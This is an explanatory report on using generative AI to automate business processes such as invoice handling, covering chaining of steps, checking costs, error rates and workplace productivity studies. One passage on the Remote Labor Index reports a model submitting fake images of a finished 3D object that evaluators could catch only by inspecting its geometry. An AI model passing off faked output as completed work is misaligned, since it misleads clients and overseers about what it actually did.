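# Generative AI in business process automation: productivity, process redesign and environmental cost

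## What generative models add to process automation, and what counts as a gain

Business process automation uses software to carry out the repeated office work that turns a request into a result, such as an order into a delivery, a complaint into an answer, or a supplier's invoice into a payment. Companies have done this for decades with programs that follow fixed instructions. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have added *generative models*, which produce text, code or images in response to an input. In office work these are mostly large language models. They can read letters and scanned forms that weren't prepared for a machine, so they can do work that older programs left to people. They also cost money to run, use electricity, and make errors that are hard to notice. To judge whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, a company has to look at the whole process and use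 more than one kind of measure.

### Paying an invoice

A *business process* is a repeatable sequence of steps that turns a request into a result, and a *case* is one run through it. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple purchasing process. An employee asks for goods, the company issues a purchase order, the supplier delivers and sends an invoice, and someone checks the invoice against the order before the company pays. Often a goods receipt also records what arrived. Comparing the invoice, order and receipt line by line is called *three-way matching*, and it is less mechanical than it sounds. In a task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems, the goods receipt is corrected for rejected units, so an invoice that used to match now bills for too many.

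In a made-up example, a company pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month. Its staff spend an average of 12 minutes on each invoice, and their time costs $40 an hour.

| Step | Staff minutes per invoice | Labour cost per invoice (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and enter its data | 4 | $2.67 |
| Match it to the order | 3 | $2.00 |
| Resolve mismatches (average over all invoices) | 3 | $2.00 |
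| Approve | 1 | $0.67 |
| Post to the accounts and pay | 1 | $0.67 |
| Total | 12 | $8.00 |

That comes to 2,000 staff hours and $80,000 a month. Real figures depend on how much of the process one counts. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026), a study of reading and checking documents, gives about 120 seconds for processing an invoice by hand. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), human reviewers needed 194 to 316 seconds to check a lawyer's invoice against billing guidelines. Neither figure includes chasing a supplier about a missing delivery.

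### Where fixed rules stop

*Rule-based automation*, software that follows fixed instructions, is an old goal. Straight-through processing, described in *Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers* (2020), aimed to spare back-office staff from repeatedly entering the same details for one financial transaction. Macros bundled a user's clicks into one command, and screen scrapers recorded and replayed mouse movements. According to *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025), these led to *robotic process automation* (RPA), which operates other programs through their screens, as a clerk would. Much of RPA's appeal is that a company can use it without altering those programs.

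Wewerka and Reichert (2020), in *Robotic Process Automation*, reviewed 63 publications and collected the conditions that suit RPA: many repetitions, standard rules, a stable environment, few exceptions, and digital, structured inputs. Only one of the definitions they compared, from the IEEE Standards Association, mentions that people must handle the exceptions. In the invented company, a script could post and pay approved invoices, and could match invoices with clean order numbers and amounts.

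Rule-based automation would struggle with free text and changing layouts. A supplier's e-mail asking to deduct two broken pumps from the March bill has no field that a rule could look up. A template that reads the total from the lower right corner fails when the supplier redesigns its invoice. *UFO2* (2025) notes that a reordered button or a renamed menu can also break a script silently.

Earlier machine learning also had trouble with new layouts. In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) used synthetic Spanish electricity bills to compare two language models with an older trained classifier. Of the values the classifier extracted, 91.86% were correct on layouts from its training and 67.20% on a new one. Given three example bills, the language models reached 95.24% and 91.50% on layouts of a different style.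 The two approaches were tested on different layouts, so the size of the gap is approximate. Without examples, the language models reached only 81% and 77%. Both are now old, but the direction of the result is to be expected, because the classifier had learned where values appear on the page, while the language models could use some knowledge of what a term such as "due date" means.

Exceptions are harder because the right answer often isn't in the invoice. Kirchdorfer and colleagues describe a hypothetical company's rules for an invoice that doesn't match its order. Staff may accept a price difference below €250 from a preferred supplier, but anything involving medical equipment goes to compliance, whatever the amount. The choice of specialist depends on the plant in one subsidiary and on the product category elsewhere. Programmers could encode these rules, but the rules are spread across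 different documents and change. A language model can read the documents, but it can't use the company's rules until someone supplies them.

### Output that varies, and errors without a message

A language model works on *tokens*, fragments of text that average a little less than an English word. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. This is why an instruction such as "return the supplier, the total and the due date" can be enough to produce an answer, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the answer is true. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of 28 earlier reviews and research agendas, lists *hallucination*, fluent output without basis in fact, among the main constraints on adoption.

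The same invoice can also produce different answers on different runs. The model usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most likely token, but it sometimes doesn't, because providers process many customers' requests in one batch and the make-up of the batch can change the result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that a provider may replace the model without changing its name.

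Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, argue that differences between a model's runs should be judged by whether they survive into later steps. They write about software development, but the idea also applies to an accounts department. Two runs can word a query to a supplier differently without affecting later steps, but if they read different invoice totals, the company pays a different amount. They propose leaving the model free within a bounded part of the work and setting in advance the conditions a result must meet before the process accepts it.

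On difficult work, results vary widely between attempts. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine mid-2026 models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, with eight attempts at each. One model got 21.5% of tasks fully right at least once, the highest share of any model. The most consistent model, a different one, got 2.6% right on all eight attempts. A single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in a process that runs 10,000 times a month.

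The errors tend to look like correct answers. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a test of document reading by a company that sells such software, describes long lists that stop early, invented values for blank fields, and plausible dates or amounts in the wrong field. *From Chaos to Automation* (2025) reports swaps between the digit 0 and the letter O in bank account numbers. A simple rule will usually catch that error in an international account number, which includes check digits, but revenue figures have no such check. In a valuation task in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model gave revenue as $2,949 million, whereas the company's filing has $2,977 million, a believable error of about 1%.

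Simple automatic checks can catch some of a model's errors. The system that Gosmar and Zenezini built, with a vendor's involvement, checks whether subtotal plus tax equals the total, whether the invoice date precedes the due date, and whether the tax rate is legally valid. On 100 real business documents, a model working straight from the PDF got every required field right in 60%. Adding software to sort, split and restructure the documents beforehand raised this to 90%, automatic checks raised it to 92.5%, and human corrections raised it to 98.5%. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary software around the model, though the sample is small.

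Checks of this sort cannot detect when an agent reads an invoice correctly but applies the wrong rule. *TRACE* (2026) describes a case in which an agent handles a $45,000 invoice under written instructions that nobody has updated since the company began requiring a purchasing review above $25,000. The supplier's database record carries a flag for that review, but the instructions don't mention the flag and the agent doesn't act on it. Every query succeeds, so no error appears.

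### Assistants, single steps and agents

Much depends on how far the model gets through a process before a person checks its work. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) classifies products partly on this basis, using published descriptions of 22 systems.

An *assistant*, which vendors often sell as a "copilot", suggests or performs one action at a time, and the user can keep or correct each result. At the invented company, it might propose an account code for the clerk to accept or change. A model can instead perform *one step* in a fixed workflow, such as reading the invoice before conventional software does the matching. The designer then decides in advance how many times the model is called and whether anyone checks the results between steps.

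An *agent* plans, uses software tools and keeps making model calls until it determines that the task is finished. In Weber's account, the number of calls is often not fixed in advance and the user sees only the outcome, though Weber defines "agent" more broadly, to cover any prompted model. Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Business Process Management*, distinguish automation, which executes a predefined workflow exactly, from autonomy, in which a system chooses how to act within set limits. These limits can be quite tight. The invoice agent sketched in *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) extracts the data, compares order and receipt, drafts a note on any mismatch and prepares the booking, but it cannot release a payment above a threshold or change supplier records.

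A *chain* is a series of consecutive steps that AI does with no human check until the end. Longer chains save more staff time, but an early misreading can affect more of the later steps.

More autonomy doesn't necessarily improve automation. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) built a script and an agent to fetch the same breast-imaging reports from a laboratory's web portal. They ran both twice, a week apart, for 69 patients.

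| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on which reports to collect | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Seconds per patient | 16 | 207 |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Change in accuracy between the two runs (percentage points) | 0.44 | 3.51 |

The agent ran on a small, cheap model, and because the portal's layout never changed, the experiment could not show any benefit from adaptability. Both programs always logged in and found every registered patient. But with a stable screen and a clear rule, the old technology was more accurate, much faster, cheaper and more consistent between runs.

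### What to count

*Time per case* can mean staff time, which is the 12 minutes, or elapsed time, which runs from the invoice's arrival to its payment. Elapsed time may be two weeks, most of it waiting. Software that halves staff time can leave elapsed time unchanged.

*Cases per month* measures the finished output of the whole process. The step with the least capacity, the *bottleneck*, limits that output, so faster data entry adds nothing if invoices then wait for a manager's approval. *Pass-through* is the share of a gain at one step that reaches finished output, and it is often well below 100%. Raising it may require *process redesign*, which means changing which steps exist, their order or who does them.

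An *error rate* needs a denominator, such as fields or documents. If an invoice has 20 fields and a model reads each correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct invoice is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or 82%. Real errors cluster on bad documents, so the true figure would usually be higher, though still below 99%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *ExtractBench Pro* that many systems now exceed 95% on the headline scores of most existing tests. On their own 100 documents, the best system extracted 61% without any error, but they built those documents to defeat current systems, so this result doesn't predict performance on ordinary invoices.

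*Unit cost* is the cost of one finished case. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) defines it for documents:

cost per success = (model use + storage + human review + retries) ÷ documents processed successfully

The cost per completed task includes the money spent on failed attempts. Claims of enormous savings often rest on a narrower measure of cost. *Better Bill GPT* reports that a model's review of a legal invoice costs $0.003 to $0.13, compared with $4.17 to $4.47 for a person's. The model's figure is too low to include paying someone to check its work.

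*Labour productivity* is output per worker or per hour worked, here 10,000 invoices over 2,000 hours, or 5 an hour. *Total factor productivity* is output relative to all inputs together, including equipment and software, with each input weighted by its share of cost. Labour productivity can rise while total factor productivity stays the same. Suppose new software cut staff time to 9.6 minutes an invoice and cost $16,000 a month. Labour productivity would rise by 25%, to 6.25 invoices an hour. Labour would cost $64,000, so the total cost would still be $80,000, or $8 an invoice. Total factor productivity would not change, because the company would have replaced labour with software of equal cost.

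Two further units, tokens and watt-hours, measure the machine's work. Providers usually charge by the token, for both the text a model takes in and the text it produces. A *watt-hour* is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, so a 10-watt lamp uses ten watt-hours in that time. The energy attributed to processing one invoice depends on the *measurement boundary*, the list of equipment and activities whose energy is counted.

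### Compared with what?

A gain is the difference between what happened and the *baseline*, which is what would have happened without the automation. Nobody can observe the baseline directly, so people commonly compare the months before and after instead, which can easily mislead. If the invented company's largest supplier switches to electronic invoices in the month the model arrives, staff time falls, and the comparison wrongly counts that drop as a gain from the model.

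*Random assignment* avoids this. The company randomly chooses which invoices go through the model and which take the old route. With 5,000 invoices in each group, both groups get about the same mix of easy and difficult ones. If staff time per invoice has a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the standard error of the difference between the groups' average times is 15 × √(2/5,000), or 0.3 minutes, so a gain of two minutes would be easy to detect.

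Because the same clerks handle both groups of invoices, they may apply what they learn on one to the other. Assigning clerks instead of invoices limits this carryover but makes the estimate less precise. With 12 clerks, six on each side, whose personal averages differ with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the standard error grows to 3 × √(2/6), about 1.7 minutes, so the same two-minute gain would be hard to distinguish from chance.

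Many companies won't withhold a tool from half their staff, but most can't install it everywhere at once. In a *staggered rollout*, offices still waiting for the tool serve as the baseline for those that have it. Suppose staff time falls from 12 minutes to 9 in the first office, and from 12 to 11 over the same months in an office without the tool. The tool's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or two minutes. This assumes that both offices would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is doubtful when managers begin with the keenest team or the worst backlog. Choosing the order at random removes that bias, but if there are only a handful of offices, they can still differ by chance.

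## Choosing which steps to hand to a model

A company automating a process has to decide which steps a model will do and where a person will check the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cost of checking depends on how the company groups the steps. A company can therefore choose the wrong steps if it considers each one separately and gives the model whatever it does more cheaply than a clerk.

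### Three ways to do a step

Their theory treats a process as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step by hand. AI can do it and a person can review the output, which makes the step *AI-assisted* ("augmented" in the paper). Or AI can do it as part of a chain, in which each output goes straight to the next AI step and a person reviews only the final output.

For any step, let *h* be the minutes it takes by hand, *c* the minutes a person needs to instruct the model and check one attempt, and *q* the probability that the attempt is right. If the attempt is wrong, the person has the model try again until it succeeds. When every attempt has the same independent chance *q*, the average number of attempts is 1/*q*. The expected staff time is then:

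| How the company does the work | Expected staff minutes |
|---|---|
| One step by hand | h |
| One AI-assisted step | c ÷ q |
| A chain of steps 1 to n | cₙ ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) |

The last row includes checking time only for the final step. Adding a step to the chain lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds but adds no checking time.

A process with only five steps allows 89 arrangements. Demirer and colleagues find the fastest by working forward through the process. At each step, they compare doing the step by hand with ending a chain there, trying every possible starting point for the chain. To each option they add the time of the fastest arrangement already found for the steps before it. The number of comparisons grows only with the square of the number of steps, so a computer can easily handle long processes.

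### One check or two

In the invented company, a clerk takes 4 minutes to read an invoice and 3 to match it to the order, or 7 minutes in all. Suppose that a model reads an invoice correctly 95% of the time and, when the reading is right, matches it correctly 95% of the time. Suppose also that any check takes 1 minute, that checks catch every error, and that a clerk who finds an error redoes the work by hand. This is more cautious than assuming the model tries again, since a model that has misread a blurred scan may well misread it again.

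Checking after each step takes (1 + 0.05 × 4) + (1 + 0.05 × 3) = 2.35 minutes on average.

Checking once at the end takes 1 + (1 − 0.95²) × 7 = 1.68 minutes.

With a single check, 9.75% of invoices fail and each failure takes the full 7 minutes to fix, so average rework rises from 0.35 to 0.68 minutes per invoice, but checking takes one minute less. Over 10,000 invoices a month, the single check saves about 111 staff hours compared with two checks, and about 886 hours compared with doing both steps by hand. These figures exclude the price of the model calls. An experiment that timed clerks on one step at a time would not measure the 111-hour saving, because it comes from removing the check between the steps.

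If the model could retry, as in the theory, the two figures would be 2.11 and 1.11 minutes, and the single check would still take less time.

### Giving AI a step that people do better

The matching can be split into finding the right order, which takes a clerk half a minute, and comparing the lines, which takes 2.5 minutes. Taken alone, finding the order is better left to the clerk, because giving it to the model would take just over a minute, nearly all of it spent on checking.

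The company saves time by having the model find the order, even though the clerk is faster and more accurate at it. If the clerk finds the order, someone has to check the model's reading first and its comparison afterwards, and the total is 1.20 + 0.50 + 1.13, or about 2.83 minutes. If the model does all three parts, each with 95% accuracy, and a clerk checks once, the total is 1 + (1 − 0.95³) × 7, or 2.00 minutes. Using the model for all three would take less time unless its accuracy at finding orders fell to about 82%.

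This departs from the usual economic logic of *comparative advantage*, in which each step goes to whoever can do it at the lower relative cost. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. If the data scientist is going to check the report anyway, having AI fetch the data as well adds no further check. That holds only if someone reading the report would notice that the data were wrong, which is a strong assumption, since a report based on last year's sales figures can look normal.

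### Where the suitable steps sit

The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In a ten-step version of the paper's example, each step takes 5 minutes by hand and 1 minute to check. AI always gets the five easy steps right but gets the five hard ones right only one time in ten. If easy and hard steps alternate, people do the hard ones by hand and check each easy one separately, which takes 25 + 5 = 30 minutes. If the easy steps come first, one check covers all five, and the total is 25 + 1 = 26 minutes. Counting the steps that AI can do would not show this difference, because the count is five out of ten in both processes.

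Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can do the background research, slides and examples in one block before class, so AI could be given the whole block. A tutor does the same work between the student's questions, so each use of AI needs its own instruction and check.

Reading and matching are consecutive steps in the invoice process, so they are good candidates for a chain. Posting an approved invoice to the accounts is also easy to automate, but it cannot join the chain as long as people handle the two steps in between, resolving mismatches and approving the invoice.

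### Why savings can suddenly accelerate

The choice between one check and two depends on how accurate the model is. With 1-minute checks that catch everything, the first two invoice steps take the following times:

| Accuracy at each step | Minutes with a check after each step | Minutes with one check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.10 | 4.57 |
| 80% | 3.40 | 3.52 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 2.33 |
| 95% | 2.35 | 1.68 |
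| 99% | 2.07 | 1.14 |

The two arrangements take the same time per invoice when accuracy is about 83%. Below that, the company should check each step, and each extra percentage point of accuracy saves 0.07 minutes per invoice. Just above it, the company should switch to the chain, and each extra point saves about 0.12 minutes.

The effect is larger when the company can also change who does the work. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps. One is short, needs a skilled worker and is hard for AI, while the other is long, needs less skill and is easy for AI. Cost is time multiplied by the skill the company has to pay for, plus the time lost when one worker hands over to another. The general quality of AI is a number α between 0 and 1, and the chance of success at a step is α raised to the power of the step's difficulty, which is 6 for the short step and 1 for the long one.

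When α is below 0.25, the company does best without AI, at a cost of 18. Between 0.25 and 0.77, AI helps with the easy step, and the cost gradually falls to about 12.5. Above 0.77, the company does best by putting both steps in a chain under one less skilled worker. The cost then drops to 4.2 at α = 0.9 and 2 at α = 1. A company in this position could see modest returns from several generations of models and a large return from the next.

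The theory also relies heavily on the checker. In the example, the chain succeeds only 16% of the time at α = 0.77, so the less skilled worker has to recognise failure in about five attempts out of six, including failures in the step that used to need an expert. If the worker can't, the drop in cost will come at a higher level of AI quality, if at all.

### Do companies actually use AI this way?

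To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues collected about 18,000 tasks from 872 US occupations in O*NET, a government database. People had judged which tasks AI could speed up, and records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude indicated which tasks people had actually used it for. No database gives the order in which people perform an occupation's tasks, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put them in order.

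Tasks done with AI tended to be next to each other. The average "chain" of them was 1.45 tasks long, clearly longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings, although an average that low means most chains were single tasks. When similar tasks were compared across occupations, a task was about 12 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before or just after it was too. This difference fell to 4 to 6 points in comparisons within occupational groups or within types of activity, and AI use two tasks away then made almost no difference.

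The third result is less firm. Among occupations with the same share of suitable tasks, those whose suitable tasks were more scattered used AI for fewer of them. This held when the researchers included tasks for which AI would need additional software, making 44% of all tasks suitable. When they counted only the 14% that AI could speed up by itself, the relationship was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

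The researchers don't claim to have found causes, and they observed only the use of Claude. Different wordings of their request to GPT-5-mini produced task orders that agreed on about four pairs in five. A larger problem is that an occupation isn't a process. A history teacher marks essays and sits on committees, but these aren't steps towards one result. The data also can't show whether AI's output went from one task to the next without a check, which is what defines a chain. When the researchers looked only at tasks that the records classed as automated, the effects of neighbouring tasks were smaller and often insignificant. So there is decent evidence that AI use clusters, but this could be because neighbouring tasks are similar. A company still has to calculate the saving from a single check using its own numbers.

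### When checks take longer or miss errors

The most doubtful number in the invoice calculation is the 1-minute check at the end. Someone checking a finished match may have to go back to the scan, the order and the goods receipt, which amounts to doing two checks. If the final check takes more than about 1 minute 40 seconds, while the separate checks still take a minute each, two checks take less time overall. With a 2-minute final check, the chain takes 2.68 minutes, against 2.35 with two checks. Two checks also take less time if every check takes under about 20 seconds, because dropping one then saves less time than the extra rework takes.

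Checks also miss some errors. The next table keeps the 1-minute checks and 95% accuracy but varies the share of errors the clerk catches. Where there are two checks, the second is assumed to catch none of the errors the first missed.

| Arrangement | Share of errors caught | Staff minutes per invoice | Wrong invoices passed, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check after each step | 100% | 2.35 | 0 |
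| Check after each step | 80% | 2.28 | 199 |
| One check at the end | 100% | 1.68 | 0 |
| One check at the end | 80% | 1.55 | 195 |
| One check at the end | 60% | 1.41 | 390 |

When clerks check work less carefully, they find fewer errors and have less to redo. A company that tracks only staff time could therefore mistake less careful checking for higher productivity.

At the same catch rate, a single final check lets through about as many wrong invoices as two separate checks. However, the final check may well catch fewer errors, because a misread figure may look convincing once the model has matched it to something. Suppose the separate checks catch 80% of errors and the final check catches 60%. The chain then saves 0.87 minutes per invoice but passes 191 more wrong invoices in every 10,000, so it saves staff time overall only if correcting a missed error takes less than about 46 minutes.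 Correcting an account code would probably take less, but recovering money from the wrong supplier could take far more.

These catch rates are invented. A company could estimate its own by slipping invoices with known errors into the clerks' normal work. It should also record how long invoices wait for a check, since an invoice that takes a minute to review can sit in a queue for days. The same delay is a familiar problem in reviewing AI-written software.

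### Estimating oversight from a company's own records

Many companies already have records that indicate how often a person would need to step in. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used the log of a multinational's purchase-to-pay process, which runs from ordering goods to paying for them. The log contains 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. The median case has five events, but one has 990.

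They described each moment in a case by the latest activity, the type of item, whether the invoice had to be verified against a goods receipt, the range the amount fell in, and whether a person or a system had acted. This gave 668 situations. For each one, they counted what had happened next in past cases.

A simulated agent then takes the most common next action, unless it has to hand over to a person. It hands over if the log has fewer than 50 examples of the situation, if the amounts involved are high, or if past practice varied too much. The measure of variation is *entropy*, in bits: two equally likely next actions give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The expected cost of a case follows directly:

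cost per case = (cost of an automated decision × decisions per case) + (extra cost of a human decision × handovers per case)

A further term can add a penalty for each wrong automated decision.

An agent can take half of the decisions in a process while people still handle part of almost every case. Lowering the limit from 2 bits to 1.5 would cut the share of decisions in the log that the agent could take from 72.2% to 53.3%, but the share of cases that would run from start to finish without a handover would fall much further, from 49.6% to 7.1%. The difference comes from a few common decision points, mostly around creating an order, recording the goods and recording the invoice. In the most recent fifth of cases, the situations that the stricter limit excludes made up 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one.

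Pal and Bhattacharya built the agent from the older four-fifths of cases and tested it on that most recent fifth:

| Limit on variation | Handovers per case | Cases with no wrong agent action | Cases with no wrong action and no handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

Per 100 cases, moving from the strictest limit to the loosest saves 112 handovers but adds about ten cases with a wrong action. The loosest limit is therefore cheaper if correcting a wrong case costs less than about 11 handovers, ignoring the small cost of automated decisions.

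The success rates are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. The agent doesn't read invoices or e-mails and can only copy the most frequent past action. The test also counts an action as wrong whenever it differs from what happened next, even if a different order would have done no harm, and it counts every human decision as right. The method is more useful for finding the decision points where a better model or a clearer rule would let the most cases proceed without handovers.

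The chain formula underestimated success at the 2-bit limit. Multiplying the probabilities of success along each case gave 40.4% of cases with no wrong action, but the actual figure was 49.6%. Successes tended to occur together because cases that start on a routine path usually stay on it. If errors in reading and matching also occur together, the expected time with a single check is lower than first calculated. In the extreme case where both steps fail on the same 5% of invoices, it is 1 + 0.05 × 7 = 1.35 minutes.

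### How quickly the answer changes

All these calculations depend on the model's accuracy, which can change within months. The Remote Labor Index, which Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced, gives some idea of the pace. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

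The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, reported scores of about 16% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July tests, 新智元 reports, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending faulty work back. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

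The arithmetic from the invoice example gives a rough estimate of how such a rise affects working time. If a person redoes failed work from scratch, using AI saves time when the chance of success is greater than the checking time divided by the time the work takes by hand. For a project that takes 11.5 hours by hand and one hour to check, the threshold is 8.7%. At the success rate of October 2025, using the agent would have taken 12.2 hours on average, longer than working by hand. At the 16% that Claude Fable 5 reached by July 2026, the average would have been 10.7 hours, about 7% less than by hand, even though the model still failed most of the time.

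The one-hour check is a guess, however, and the index gives reason to doubt it. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with AI evaluators that it had calibrated on older models. The AI evaluators overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of the finished object, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D file and inspecting its geometry.

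The index also leaves out much of what matters in an accounts department. It is an average over many different projects, so it doesn't measure whether an agent would treat the ten-thousandth invoice like the first. Each project comes with a client's brief and the necessary files, whereas the right response to a mismatched invoice may depend on rules scattered across a company's own documents. A nearly correct job also earns no credit, though an employee might finish it in minutes.

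The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered six models, including the two newer ones in its title, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for employees. Work of that quality can save time as a draft for someone to correct, but it is a weak basis for a long chain of steps with one quick check at the end.

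## Measuring the effect on the people who do the work

The minutes and success rates in the invoice example are invented. To find real ones, a company has to compare staff who have a model with staff who don't. Researchers have made such comparisons in customer support, accounting, consulting and software development, and their results range from large gains to a loss. Much of the variation comes from differences in whose work they compared, what they timed, and whether they counted everyone with access to the model or only those who used it.

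### The first large workplace study

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers at a Fortune 500 software company. An assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models monitored each customer chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced the assistant to different workers at different times.

With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Support workers often handle several chats at once, so this measure has three parts:

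issues resolved per hour = chats handled at once × (60 ÷ minutes per chat) × share of chats resolved

Suppose a worker handles two chats at once, spends 40 minutes on each and resolves 80% of them, or 2.4 issues an hour. If the assistant lets the worker handle an average of 2.1 chats at once, spend 37 minutes on each and resolve 81%, the worker resolves 2.76 issues an hour. That is 15% more, although none of the three measures changed by more than 8%. These numbers are made up, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same three kinds of change, with only a small rise in the share of chats resolved.

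The assistant helped beginners most. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved about 30% more issues per hour with it, and workers with two months' experience did as well with it as those with more than six months' experience did without it. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. A company that constantly trains new staff would therefore gain more than one with long-serving clerks. It might also keep more of its new staff, since fewer new workers quit when they had the assistant.

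Some of the gain came from learning. When the software was down and offered no suggestions, workers still did better than they had before they first got it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. This learning helps the company but makes the software's effect harder to measure. If the invented company let its clerks use a model only on alternate days, they would still apply what they had learned from it on the other days, so comparing days with and without the model would understate its benefit.

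The paper first appeared in April 2023, so the model it studied is several generations old. The paper also covers only one company, which chose the rollout order itself.

### Access and use

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, later ran a randomised trial of a similar tool, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered 5,940 people with less than a year in the job who handled refunds, exchanges and other after-sales problems on the company's shopping platform, Taobao. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, a random 2,895 of them had an assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen models, that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The other 3,045 worked as before.

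On an average day, a worker with access to the assistant used a suggestion in 28.7% of chats. About 18% of these workers never used one, and 6% used one in every chat. Because workers with access did not always use the assistant, there are two effects to estimate. The effect of *access* is the average difference between everyone who had the tool and everyone who didn't. The effect of *use* is the difference it made in the chats where workers took a suggestion.

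Comparing users with non-users would give the wrong answer for the effect of use. The workers who used the assistant most had lower ratings, longer chats and less experience before the trial, so the comparison would blame the tool for their weaknesses. The random assignment offers a way round this. If access affects results only through use, then:

effect of use ≈ effect of access ÷ share of chats in which workers with access used the tool

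Access cut the time needed to identify a customer's issue by 7.9%. Dividing that by 0.287 gives 27.5%, close to the 27.6% that Ni and colleagues got from a fuller statistical model. They also checked the assumption by looking at workers who had access but never used it, and found no significant change in those workers' results.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | −7.9% | −27.6% |
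| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 (percentage points) | −1.2 | −5.4 |
| Repeat contact about the same issue within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

A company deciding whether to buy a tool for all its employees needs to know the average effect of giving them access, because that average includes people who will ignore the tool. The effect on people who use it indicates what wider use might bring, but only if reluctant employees would gain as much from using it as current users do.

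The difference between the effect of offering an assistant and the effect of using it could be large for the invented company. Suppose the company offers an assistant on a random half of its 10,000 monthly invoices, clerks use it on 30% of those, and average staff time on that half falls from 12 minutes to 11.4. The assistant then saves an average of 0.6 minutes per invoice on which it is offered, or 2 minutes per invoice on which it is used. At that rate of use, offering it on every invoice would save 100 hours a month. A sales presentation that applied the 2-minute saving to every invoice would show 333 hours.

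Low use also makes the effect harder to detect. With 5,000 invoices in each group, the standard error of the difference was 0.3 minutes, so a saving of 0.6 minutes is barely distinguishable from chance. Clerks used the tool on only 30% of invoices, and the sample size needed is inversely proportional to the square of that share. The company would therefore need about 11 times as many invoices to measure the effect of use as precisely as if clerks used the tool every time.

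In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues found a similar gap in other office work. In their six-month trial, half of 6,000 workers got an AI tool inside the software they already used for e-mail, documents and meetings. Those who used it spent three hours less on e-mail each week, a fall of 25%. The average fall among all workers given access, including those who didn't use the tool, was 1.4 hours.

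### From a faster step to a faster chat

Alibaba's assistant cut the time workers took to identify the issue by 27.6%, but it shortened the whole chat by only 4.1%. Identifying the issue took 36 seconds of an average 466-second chat, so the cut to that step saved about 10 seconds. The whole chat was about 19 seconds shorter because workers also replied faster later on, after the assistant had stopped making suggestions. The assistant could not shorten much of the remaining time, because customers took 261 seconds of the average chat to reply, and workers sometimes had to ask a seller or wait for approval.

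Cutting a minute from a chat does not necessarily free a minute of staff time. The average worker was handling 2.7 chats at once, and Ni and colleagues detected no change in the time workers spent typing. For a company deciding how many people it needs, issues resolved per paid hour is a better measure than chat length.

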